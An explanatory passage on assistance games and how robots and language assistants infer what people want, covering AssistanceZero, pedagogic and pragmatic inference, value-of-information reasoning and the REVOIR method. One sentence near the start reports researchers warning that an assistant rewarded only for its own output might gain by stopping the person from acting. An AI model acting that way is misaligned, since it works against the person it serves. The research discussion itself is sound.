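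Laidlaw and colleagues began with a fixed model of the person, trained to imitate recorded players, and looked for the assistant that would work best with it. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error, failed to produce a useful assistant. At first the assistant doesn't know the goal, so most of its blocks are wrong, and it learns to build almost nothing. The shared score is also a noisy measure of the assistant's own choices, because it also depends on what the person does. PPO did a little better when the researchers scored the assistant only for its own blocks. They point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks that it could place itself.

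Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman Go and chess program. A neural network takes the history of the game and outputs promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of how well the rest of the game will go, the probable type of block at each position in the finished house, and the person's probable next action. To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations using the predicted human actions, and scores each step by its average reward over the houses that are still plausible. This resembles acting on the mean reward, except that the program predicts the house again after each simulated human action. The search can therefore favour a move because the assistant will have more information about the house by the time it has to commit.

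The researchers tested the assistants with the simulated person on houses that neither had met in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

An assistant trained with a simulated person is useful only if real people behave similarly, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with recordings of five players. Two of the models pursued only reward, and one of these approximated noisy rationality, the standard model of human choice. Both predicted the players' actions poorly and built too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. A model that combined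 imitation with planning matched people best overall, finishing 26% of a house in three minutes and 91% in twenty, when people had finished 95%. Assistants trained with the two reward-pursuing models were the least helpful when paired with the other human models, so noisy rationality was a bad choice in this task for a robot that has to anticipate someone's next move.

With the combined human model, the simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero. An assistant that predicted the person's next action and carried it out when confident, as code-completion tools do, reduced the number only to 240. After further training to imitate an expert human helper, the number was 241. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would have required people to judge single moves, such as whether the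 assistant should step left or up.

In the user study, 16 people each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and they then built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone. Several were impressed that after someone corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would break the rest. The study was small, however, and the participants were copying an assigned house that the game displayed as a transparent blueprint. It shows that an assistant can infer a precise goal from a vast number of possibilities, but most people have no such detailed plan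 of what they want from a household robot.

### How well can two learners do?

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a game with T rounds. In each round the person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. θ can change from round to round, as it does for someone who drinks coffee in the morning and tea at night, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play starts. The assistant sees the reward it earned, unlike the robot in the original game, but not what another response would have earned.

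This assistant has no prior and no observation model, so it can't use Bayes' rule to interpret what the person does. The players have to work out what their actions mean as they go. Suppose the person can put out a red cup or a blue one, and the assistant then makes coffee or tea. Red for coffee and blue for tea works perfectly, and so does the reverse, but if the person uses one code and the assistant uses the other, every drink will be wrong.

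Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward earned).

The factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the best possible total that the players aim for. For α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, the paper gives fast algorithms for both players whose regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so if the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the players' average is sure to approach at least 0.57. If the players share a code from the start that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, the rate improves to √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

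The factor of 0.632 comes from the difficulty of finding a good pair of policies. With ten possible preferences and four actions for each player, there are 4¹⁴ pairs, about 268 million. But once the assistant's response to each of the person's actions is fixed, the person only has to pick the action that leads to the best result for today's θ. The assistant's policy is like a menu, and adding an item helps less when the menu already has many good options. For problems with such diminishing returns, fast algorithms can guarantee 63.2% of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every assistance game unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check has a fast randomised algorithm. Few computer scientists believe this. The limit applies to the worst case, and players can do much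 better in an easy game like the one with the cups.

They also show that learning is fundamentally limited if θ can depend on earlier rounds, as when a run of bad coffee puts someone off coffee. Even with a fixed sequence, the guarantee holds only if the person meets demanding conditions. In every round, the person must compute good policies for both players from all their past preferences, then follow their own policy. They must also change policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

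## How should a robot interpret actions meant to teach it?

People may act differently when they know a robot is watching. They might make a show of walking round the rug, or pause with the coffee jar in their hand. The robot's observation model then has to cover what the person would have done if they had wanted something else, which depends on their whole policy. But if the person acts with the robot's conclusions in mind, their policy also depends on how the robot updates its beliefs.

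### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a small example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what the person made, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

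Suppose the person makes two staples. Starting from the same prior, the robot will draw different conclusions depending on how it expects people to act. If it expects them to make whatever is worth most to them at that moment, it concludes that θ is below 1/2, with a mean of 1/4. If it expects them to make one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, it concludes that θ is below 1/3, with a mean of 1/6.

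An expert who ignores the robot makes one paperclip and one staple only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this will make 90 staples if the person makes two staples, 90 paperclips if they make two paperclips, and 50 of each if they make one of each. A person who knows how the robot will respond should count its output as well as their own when choosing what to make.

| Person makes | Worth of person's items | Worth of robot's items | Total |
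|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 2θ | 90θ | 92θ |

Making one of each gives the highest total when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). At θ = 0.49, the person gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead of two staples, which would have been worth 1.02. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

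Once people act this way, a robot that sees someone make one of each can infer only that θ is somewhere in that range. Its best responses stay the same, so the two policies are in equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. A robot that still expected an expert would also make 50 of each, but it would be certain that θ was exactly 0.5, and no later evidence could change that belief.

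Averaged over the prior, teaching adds only about 0.27 to a total of 69, since few people have preferences in the range where it helps. But the example still proves that an expert demonstration isn't always the best response to a robot that expects one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if they earn somewhat less reward.

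### Showing and doing

They also ran a larger test with simulated people. The person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward for each square depended on how close it was to 3 or 10 known points, with θ giving the weight of each point. An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was but little else. An *instructive demonstration* used the path τ that maximises

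φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the sum of the features along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with preference θ, and η sets how much reward the person will give up to match that total. In one example, the instructive path passed through both high-reward areas.

Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters θ, robots that saw instructive demonstrations lost less reward afterwards and inferred reward functions closer to the true ones, both with 3 features and with 10. The results also depended on β, how rational the robot assumes the person is, and an intermediate value worked best. A robot that assumes β = 0 learns nothing from a demonstration. A robot that assumes a very high β expects to see only the optimal path, and because many values of θ share the same optimal path, the person cannot show which one is theirs.

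Real people also change what they do when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) reports an experiment in which 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Half just had to reach the goal, while the others had to show a partner which goal was the right one. On trials where one route distinguished the goal better than another, the people who were teaching took the better route 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the others.

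In a second experiment, with 58 people, stepping on a coloured tile either was harmless or lost them two points, depending on the colour. People who were teaching detoured across the harmless colours and revisited squares far more often than people who were simply doing the task, yet earned as many points. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was simply doing the task, inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers than from the others.

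### When each anticipates the other

A *pedagogic* person chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and a *pragmatic* robot interprets actions as chosen that way. A *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as though they were alone. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combine the first two in a single pair of equations:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

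b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ).

The first equation is the noisy-choice formula, except that Q now depends on the robot's belief b and action a_R as well as on the state. Q measures how well the pair can expect to do if the person takes action a_H, which depends on the robot's next belief, b′. The second equation gives b′, but it uses the probabilities from the first. A solution is therefore a fixed point, where the person's choices and the robot's interpretation of them are consistent. Fisac and colleagues find these solutions by working backwards from the end of the game.

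In one simulation, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. The person waits instead of chopping spinach, which belongs only in the salad. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have chopped spinach to confirm its belief, so it concludes that the person wants soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to infer this.

With four possible recipes and β = 5, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot made the right meal 97% of the time, while a literal robot paired with a person who ignored its uncertainty did so 46% of the time. At β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because noise obscured the teaching.

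This comparison changed both players at once. In a similar cooking game, Malik and colleagues separately varied the person's behaviour and the robot's assumption about it, and the person's behaviour mattered much more. Averaged over four robots, pedagogic people got the right recipe more than 90% of the time. People who acted as though alone got it 70% of the time if they were perfectly rational and 41% if they were noisy. Averaged over the people, three of the robots scored 76% or 77%, and a literal robot that expected noise scored 66%.

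*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) found that pedagogic teaching and pragmatic learning both helped in experiments with artificial teachers and learners. Demonstrations identified the goal 82% of the time when the teacher simply did the task and 100% of the time when the teacher was pedagogic. A pragmatic learner with a pedagogic teacher mastered every goal twice as fast as a literal learner with an ordinary teacher.

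There can be more than one fixed point, just as either code worked with the red and blue cups. Fisac and colleagues point out that people tend to settle on the most obvious code, but the equations do not include this tendency.

### The inference ceiling

Computing such equilibria is usually slow. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a short chain of reasoning is enough. Each level in the chain responds to the one before:

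| Level | Who | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Person | Acts as though alone |
| R1 | Literal robot | The person is H0 |
| H2 | Pedagogic person | The robot is R1 |
| R3 | Pragmatic robot | The person is H2 |

Their example is a game with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one block before the robot adds another. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each block earns a point if it is placed correctly and loses a point if it isn't.

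Suppose the person puts their block at the side. A perfectly rational H0 who wants the low shape always does this. An H0 who wants the L does it half the time, because they can place its last two blocks in either order. The side block therefore doubles the odds that the person wants the low shape. If b is the robot's prior probability for the low shape, R1's posterior is

2b / (1 + b).

No value of β can raise R1's posterior above this *inference ceiling*, because assuming a noisier person makes the side block weaker evidence. More generally, if an action is one of k optimal actions under one goal and one of m under another, seeing a perfectly rational person take it multiplies the odds of the first goal over the second by m/k.

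The robot should add a second side block only if it thinks the low shape is more likely than not. Doubling the odds is enough only if they started above 1 to 2, which is a prior of 1/3. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the person wants the low shape. If they put their block at the side, R1's belief in the low shape rises only to 0.33, so it puts the last block on top and completes an L. If they put their block on top, R1 becomes certain that they want an L and puts the last block at the side to complete it. The person can't get the low shape whatever they do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, because no available action will correct its mistake.

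### Removing the ceiling

R3 is not limited by the ceiling because H2 has a reason to choose between actions that are equally good for H0. H2 assumes that R1 is noisily rational, with its own rationality parameter β_R, so R1 sometimes picks the worse option. With a prior of 0.2 and β_R = 1, R1 follows a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The person's expected scores are then as follows.

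| Person wants | Puts block at the side | Puts block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L should now put their block on top, because that leaves R1 in no doubt and less likely to spoil the shape. If H2 is perfectly rational, only someone who wants the low shape will put a block at the side. So when R3 sees a side block, it becomes certain of the low shape, whatever its prior was, and adds another side block.

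Nobody gives up any reward to send these signals, because both placements were equally good for building an L and the side was already the right choice for the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* if every goal has its own signals and sending them never loses reward. They prove that in such games a perfectly rational H2 and a perfectly rational R3 are an optimal pair, so there is no need to consider further levels. Their algorithm checks the condition and finds the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The proof doesn't cover the paperclip game, because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 in reward to send the right signal. It also doesn't cover games in which one action is H2's best choice for two different goals.

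R3's conclusion is weaker when the person is noisier. In the same example, with β_R still at 1, R3's belief in the low shape after a side block is 0.95 if the person's β is 10, 0.71 if it is 5, and 0.31 if it is 1. The last value is below R1's ceiling.

The result also depends on the mistakes that H2 expects from R1. If R1 never made mistakes, it would build an L after either placement, and someone who wanted an L would have no reason to choose one over the other. For a side block to change R3's decision, the person needs a β of about 2.7 when β_R = 1 and about 545 when β_R = 10. The behavioural estimates of β cited earlier are between 1 and 4 when rescaled to rewards from −2 to 2. The designer can set β_R to 1 in the robot's calculation, but the resulting interpretation is right only if people expect the robot to make mistakes or have learned the same code in some other way.

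### What if the person isn't teaching?

A pragmatic robot can infer too much from someone who isn't trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that doesn't know whether it may cross the grass. A pedagogic person who doesn't mind would walk on the grass to show this, so a pragmatic robot that sees someone on the pavement concludes that the grass is forbidden. But a literal person who doesn't mind walks on the pavement half the time.

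Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows, apart from ties:

1. Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot
2. Pedagogic person, literal robot
3. Literal person, literal robot
4. Literal person, pragmatic robot

A pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so this pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. That second pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot, because the person took up teaching to improve on those results. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so this third pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pragmatic robot. This ranking holds even if the person isn't perfectly rational, as long as teaching a literal robot doesn't make the results worse. Mistaking a literal person for a teacher is therefore at least as bad as mistaking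 a teacher for a literal person.

They then tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from the second experiment by Ho and colleagues. Each robot had to guess which of eight reward functions was the true one. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse when people were just doing the task than the literal robot did when people were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic robot even when people were teaching, although this difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

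One reason is that people told to teach don't always do so in the way the model expects. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also differ from the model in other ways, which the paper doesn't identify.

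A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but it didn't improve the pragmatic robot's guesses about their preferences. Milli and Dragan show with a numerical example that a model can be better at predicting actions and worse at inferring preferences. In the example, the robot assumes that two preferences are equally common when one is twice as common as the other, and the less accurate model of behaviour happens to offset this mistake. If the robot knew how common each preference was, it would infer preferences better with the more accurate model.

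Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, which may mean keeping them simple. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) pursues a related idea with a robot arm that explains which feature it is unsure about before asking for a demonstration.

A pilot study by Malik and colleagues is more favourable to pragmatic robots. Twelve people cooked with a virtual robot of each kind, and ten preferred the pragmatic one. It was significantly more successful than the other robot when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were two, three or four. The researchers told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the study doesn't show what happens when people don't know. Many participants nevertheless said they behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

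Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to Milli and Dragan with a different standard. They argue that even if the robot's model of the person is wrong, a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does and so gives them more control over the result. They also say that it reduces the overconfidence of literal robots. The block game makes it possible to compare the two standards. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape and perfectly rational players, the average scores are:

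| | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person (H0) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic person (H2) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The literal robot always builds an L, which suits four people in five. The pragmatic robot always builds the low shape for people who want it, even if they aren't trying to teach, because they put their block at the side anyway. However, literal people who want an L also put their block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then becomes certain of the wrong shape. So it can be overconfident too. But these people could avoid the error by putting their block on top, whereas people who want the low shape can't get it from the literal robot.

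These scores agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking, but a designer can't choose a robot from the ranking alone, because it compares mistakes about two different kinds of people and the designer has to choose one robot for whoever uses it. At a prior of 0.2, the pragmatic robot has the higher average score if more than half of people are pedagogic. That threshold falls to one in seven at a prior of 0.3 and rises to 98% at 0.01. If the prior is above 1/3, the two robots behave identically.

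The block game proves that a literal robot can leave someone with no way to get what they want, and that interpreting the same two moves differently can fix this without making the outcome worse for people who use the code. It had no human participants, so it can't show how many people would use the code, or whether someone who got the wrong shape would work out that they should have put their block on top.

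## When should the robot ask, and when should it act?

When a person's actions leave the robot unsure what they want, it can often find out by asking. But questions interrupt people, and some answers wouldn't change what the robot does next. Decision theorists, including Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966, worked out how to calculate the expected value of an answer. A robot can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask.

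### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much the expected reward of the best action rises because the robot makes an observation before acting:

VOI = E_o[ max_a U(a, b_o) ] − max_a U(a, b).

U(a, b) is the expected reward of action a under belief b, and b_o is the robot's belief after observation o. E_o averages over the observations the robot might make, weighted by how likely the robot thinks each one is.

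Suppose the right drink is now worth 10 to the person and the wrong one −10, and the robot believes with probability 0.7 that they want coffee. Making coffee without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the person's answer always matched their preference, the robot would always make the right drink, so acting on the answer would be worth 10, which is 6 more than not asking. If the answer the robot hears is right only 80% of the time, acting on it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, which is 2 more than not asking. In that case, the robot should ask if the inconvenience to the person is less than 2 on the same scale.

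A free answer can never have a negative value. For any one action, U(a, b) is an average of rewards with the belief as weights, so it is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The value of the best action follows whichever line is highest, which makes it a convex function, one that never bends downwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of the robot's possible later beliefs is its present belief, so

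E_o[ max_a U(a, b_o) ] ≥ max_a U(a, E_o[b_o]) = max_a U(a, b).

A robot that hears an answer can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proof. The proof requires that the question change only what the assistant knows, not which actions are available or what they are worth. This condition fails if, for example, the question wakes the person up.

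The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the robot's observation model. If the running tap has made answers random but the robot believes they are 80% reliable, it will follow them, make the right drink half the time and average 0 instead of 4.

### Answers that cannot change the decision

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the person wanting coffee, and it can ask the same 80% reliable question. If it hears "coffee", the probability rises to 0.97. If it hears "tea", the probability falls to 0.69. The robot will make coffee either way, so the answer has no value for this decision, even though it reduces the robot's uncertainty on average. *Information gain* measures this expected reduction in uncertainty, or entropy, usually in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

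| Belief in coffee | Value of acting now | Value of acting after the answer | Value of information | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.24 bits |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 bits |

At a belief of 0.8, the robot is as likely to be right without the answer as with it, so the answer has no value, even though the information gain stays above zero until the robot is certain.

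Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when questions are free and the reward for acting is the logarithm of the probability that the robot assigns to the person's true preference. Information gain is therefore the right measure for a robot whose only job is to report what the person wants, but for a robot that makes drinks, reducing uncertainty is valuable only as far as it improves the drinks.

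### Planning over beliefs

A robot that can ask more than once has to consider what it will do after each answer. If every question costs c, the value of having belief b is

V(b) = max { max_a U(a, b), −c + Σ_o P(o | b) V(b_o) }.

The first term is the value of acting now, and the second is the value of asking. V appears on both sides because the robot can ask again after getting an answer. This is the planning problem of a POMDP, with the belief as the state.

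Boutilier objected to programs that look only one question ahead, and the drinks example shows why. At a belief of 0.9, one answer is worth nothing, so a robot that considers only one question makes coffee without asking. A robot that can ask up to twice, with independent errors in the answers, stops if it first hears "coffee". If it first hears "tea", which has a probability of 0.26, its belief falls to 0.69 and a second answer is worth 2.15. The plan is therefore worth 0.26 × 2.15 = 0.56 before subtracting the burden of asking. It uses 1.26 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each question is less than about 0.44.

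Exact planning of this kind is too slow for most real tasks, and one popular shortcut, QMDP, removes the reason to ask. It scores each action by

Q(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) Q(s, a),

where the state s includes the person's preference and Q(s, a) is what the action would be worth if the robot could see the state from then on. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) puts it, the method treats all partial observability as disappearing after a single step.

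Suppose the robot's belief is 0.7, asking a question carries a penalty of 1, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the drink by 0.9. QMDP scores making coffee at 4. It scores asking at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, because it assumes that the robot will know the preference by the next round. But it makes the same assumption about waiting, which has no penalty and so scores 9. The robot therefore waits, learns nothing, and makes the same choice every round, so it never asks or makes a drink. The correct value of asking is at least −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, which is higher than the value of making coffee at once.

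*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) identifies the general problem that a planner that assumes its uncertainty will vanish assigns no value to gathering information. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025), such a planner may still learn something, but only incidentally.

A robot can do well enough without seeking information if the person keeps supplying evidence anyway. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) deliberately uses QMDP for a robot that helps a user steer it towards a goal. The robot learns from the user's continuous input, and it can react quickly because QMDP requires little computation. The paper adds that users would probably find constant questions frustrating.

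Even planners that account for learning can undervalue it when they have little time to plan. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) examines POMCP, a planner that estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. In the standard test, one door hides a tiger and another hides a pot of gold, so it is better to gather information before opening either. But gathering information delays the reward, so POMCP tends to run fewer simulations of it. The benefit also appears only in simulations where the right actions happen to follow. The estimates become accurate with unlimited time, but a robot in conversation has to reply within seconds.

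Another shortcut is to keep asking until the entropy of the belief falls below a threshold. Suppose the robot is also unsure which of eight mugs is the person's favourite, though all of them are in the dishwasher. The entropy is 0.88 bits for the drink and 3 bits for the mug, and the threshold is 1 bit. If the robot picks the question with the largest information gain, it asks about the mug. The entropy then falls to 0.88 bits, so the robot stops asking and makes coffee with a 30% chance of being wrong.

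The same threshold can stop a robot from asking when it should. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person has a nut allergy, which is only 0.08 bits of entropy. Coffee with almond milk is worth 10 to someone without the allergy and −5,000 to someone with it, while plain coffee is worth 8 to anyone. Without asking, the robot should make plain coffee. A reliable answer would let it serve almond milk in the 99% of cases where there is no allergy and plain coffee in the rest, for an average of 9.98, which is 1.98 more than it gets without asking.

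### Which comparison to show

A robot also has to choose what to ask. If it learns by asking which of two motions the person prefers, there may be hundreds of thousands of possible pairs. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues used *volume removal*, which picks the pair whose answer should eliminate the most candidate values of θ.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this measure. It depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split, so a question comparing two identical motions gets a top score even though the answer teaches the robot nothing. The method worked in practice because the search usually settled on another question first, but it still tended to produce hard comparisons. For example, a robot learning how fast to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

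Bıyık and colleagues used information gain instead, which they write as

H(answer) − E_θ[ H(answer | θ) ].

Information gain is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus how uncertain the person would be about the answer, averaged over their possible preferences. If the two motions are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the information gain is zero. If the person would clearly prefer one motion, and the robot considers each equally likely to be the preferred one, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is zero, so the robot gains a full bit. The measure therefore favours questions that are easy to answer, without needing a separate term for ease.

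In four simulated tasks, robots learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then had 15 people answer questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answer questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the motions the robot learned from those questions.

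Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the information gain of each question, and prove that the robot should stop as soon as no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Looking one question ahead is enough because, under their model, two answers together never give more information than the sum of what each would give alone. Gains in reward don't follow this rule. At a belief of 0.9, each answer about the drink is worth nothing alone, but two together are worth 0.56. The stopping rule therefore doesn't carry over to a robot that maximises reward. It also requires someone to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

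A robot chooses less useful questions when its beliefs about human preferences are inaccurate. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that first learns from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot then starts with a confident but wrong belief about whether the mug should stay away from people, and wastes its first questions on correcting that belief.

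Their method starts by diagnosing which features the person demonstrated well, which they neglected, and which are irrelevant. The robot keeps its belief about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the third has almost no weight. It still picks comparisons by information gain, but most of its questions now concern the neglected features because it is most uncertain about those. It can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on those.

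Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, the corrected belief improved the reward of the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved learning, and they worked better together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. However, Merker and colleagues told the robot which features the person had neglected, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot misjudges this.

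In simulation, when only one feature was missing, performance with explanations rose at first and then declined as the questions continued. If the answers concern only the distance from people, the robot can't learn from them how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. One participant said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

### A language assistant that weighs each question

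Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the value of information to assistants built on language models. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game with a fixed model of the user. At each turn it goes through the following steps:

1. A language model proposes several interpretations of the request and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores serve as the assistant's belief.
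2. The model suggests several questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each interpretation in mind, updates the belief, and estimates how good its action would then be.
3. REVOIR subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the reply. It asks the best question if the result exceeds the value of acting now, and otherwise acts.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define "value of information" as the total expected value after the robot gets an answer, whereas the usual definition counts only the improvement over acting now. By their definition, the 80% reliable answer about coffee has a value of 6 instead of 2. This doesn't change the decision, because REVOIR compares the figure with the value of acting now.

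The value of acting now also includes what the robot can learn from a correction. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the person wants coffee. The right drink is worth 10 to them, and drinking the wrong one is worth −10. If they can exchange a wrong drink for the right one, and the exchange reduces the value by 3, making coffee at once is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 3) = 9.1. Asking a perfectly reliable question reduces the value by 1, to 9, so the robot should make coffee. If the person had to drink whatever arrived, making coffee at once would be worth only 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, and the robot should ask.

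The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. A language model played the user and graded the final answer from 0 to 1. The comparison included REIGN, a version of REVOIR that maximises information gain, and a version that asks until its entropy is low enough.

With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and no chance of correction, REVOIR scored 0.553 and asked 5.6 questions per conversation. REIGN scored at most 0.540, even though it asked up to nine questions. The entropy rule scored 0.522 with 3.9 questions, and answering without asking scored 0.495. A majority vote over 20 sampled responses scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used over three times as much text.

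The methods differed more when the user could correct a wrong answer. With the same settings in both conditions, REVOIR went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections. The entropy rule, whose threshold the researchers tuned separately for each condition, went from 3.9 questions to 9.9 questions and two corrections. It cannot account for the possibility that a correction burdens the user less than a question.

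Giving a model more time to think did not replace this calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini decided whether to ask, it asked very few questions at its higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite covered several interpretations in one answer. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from five versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions. The grader did not penalise length, so asking a question could add little to an answer that covered every interpretation.

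The second test, ADAPT, uses a text simulation of a household with more than 230 objects. The assistant makes breakfast for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Its score is the share of these preferences it satisfies.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 |
| Reasons before each step (ReAct) | 36.1% | 2.3 |
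| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

These figures are for people whose profiles were among the examples or the training data. For new people, REVOIR with examples satisfied 56.0% of preferences and the fine-tuned assistant satisfied 42.9%. Across both groups, REVOIR did 13 to 15 percentage points better, with about a fifth as many questions and no training. It also beat the assistant that always asked. More answers can't hurt an ideal learner, so that assistant must have made poor use of the answers it got.

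Much of REVOIR's gain came from how it represented its beliefs about preferences. Its best version keeps a separate probability for each possible preference. Another version used the same rule for deciding when to ask but weighed a handful of complete profiles instead. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct.

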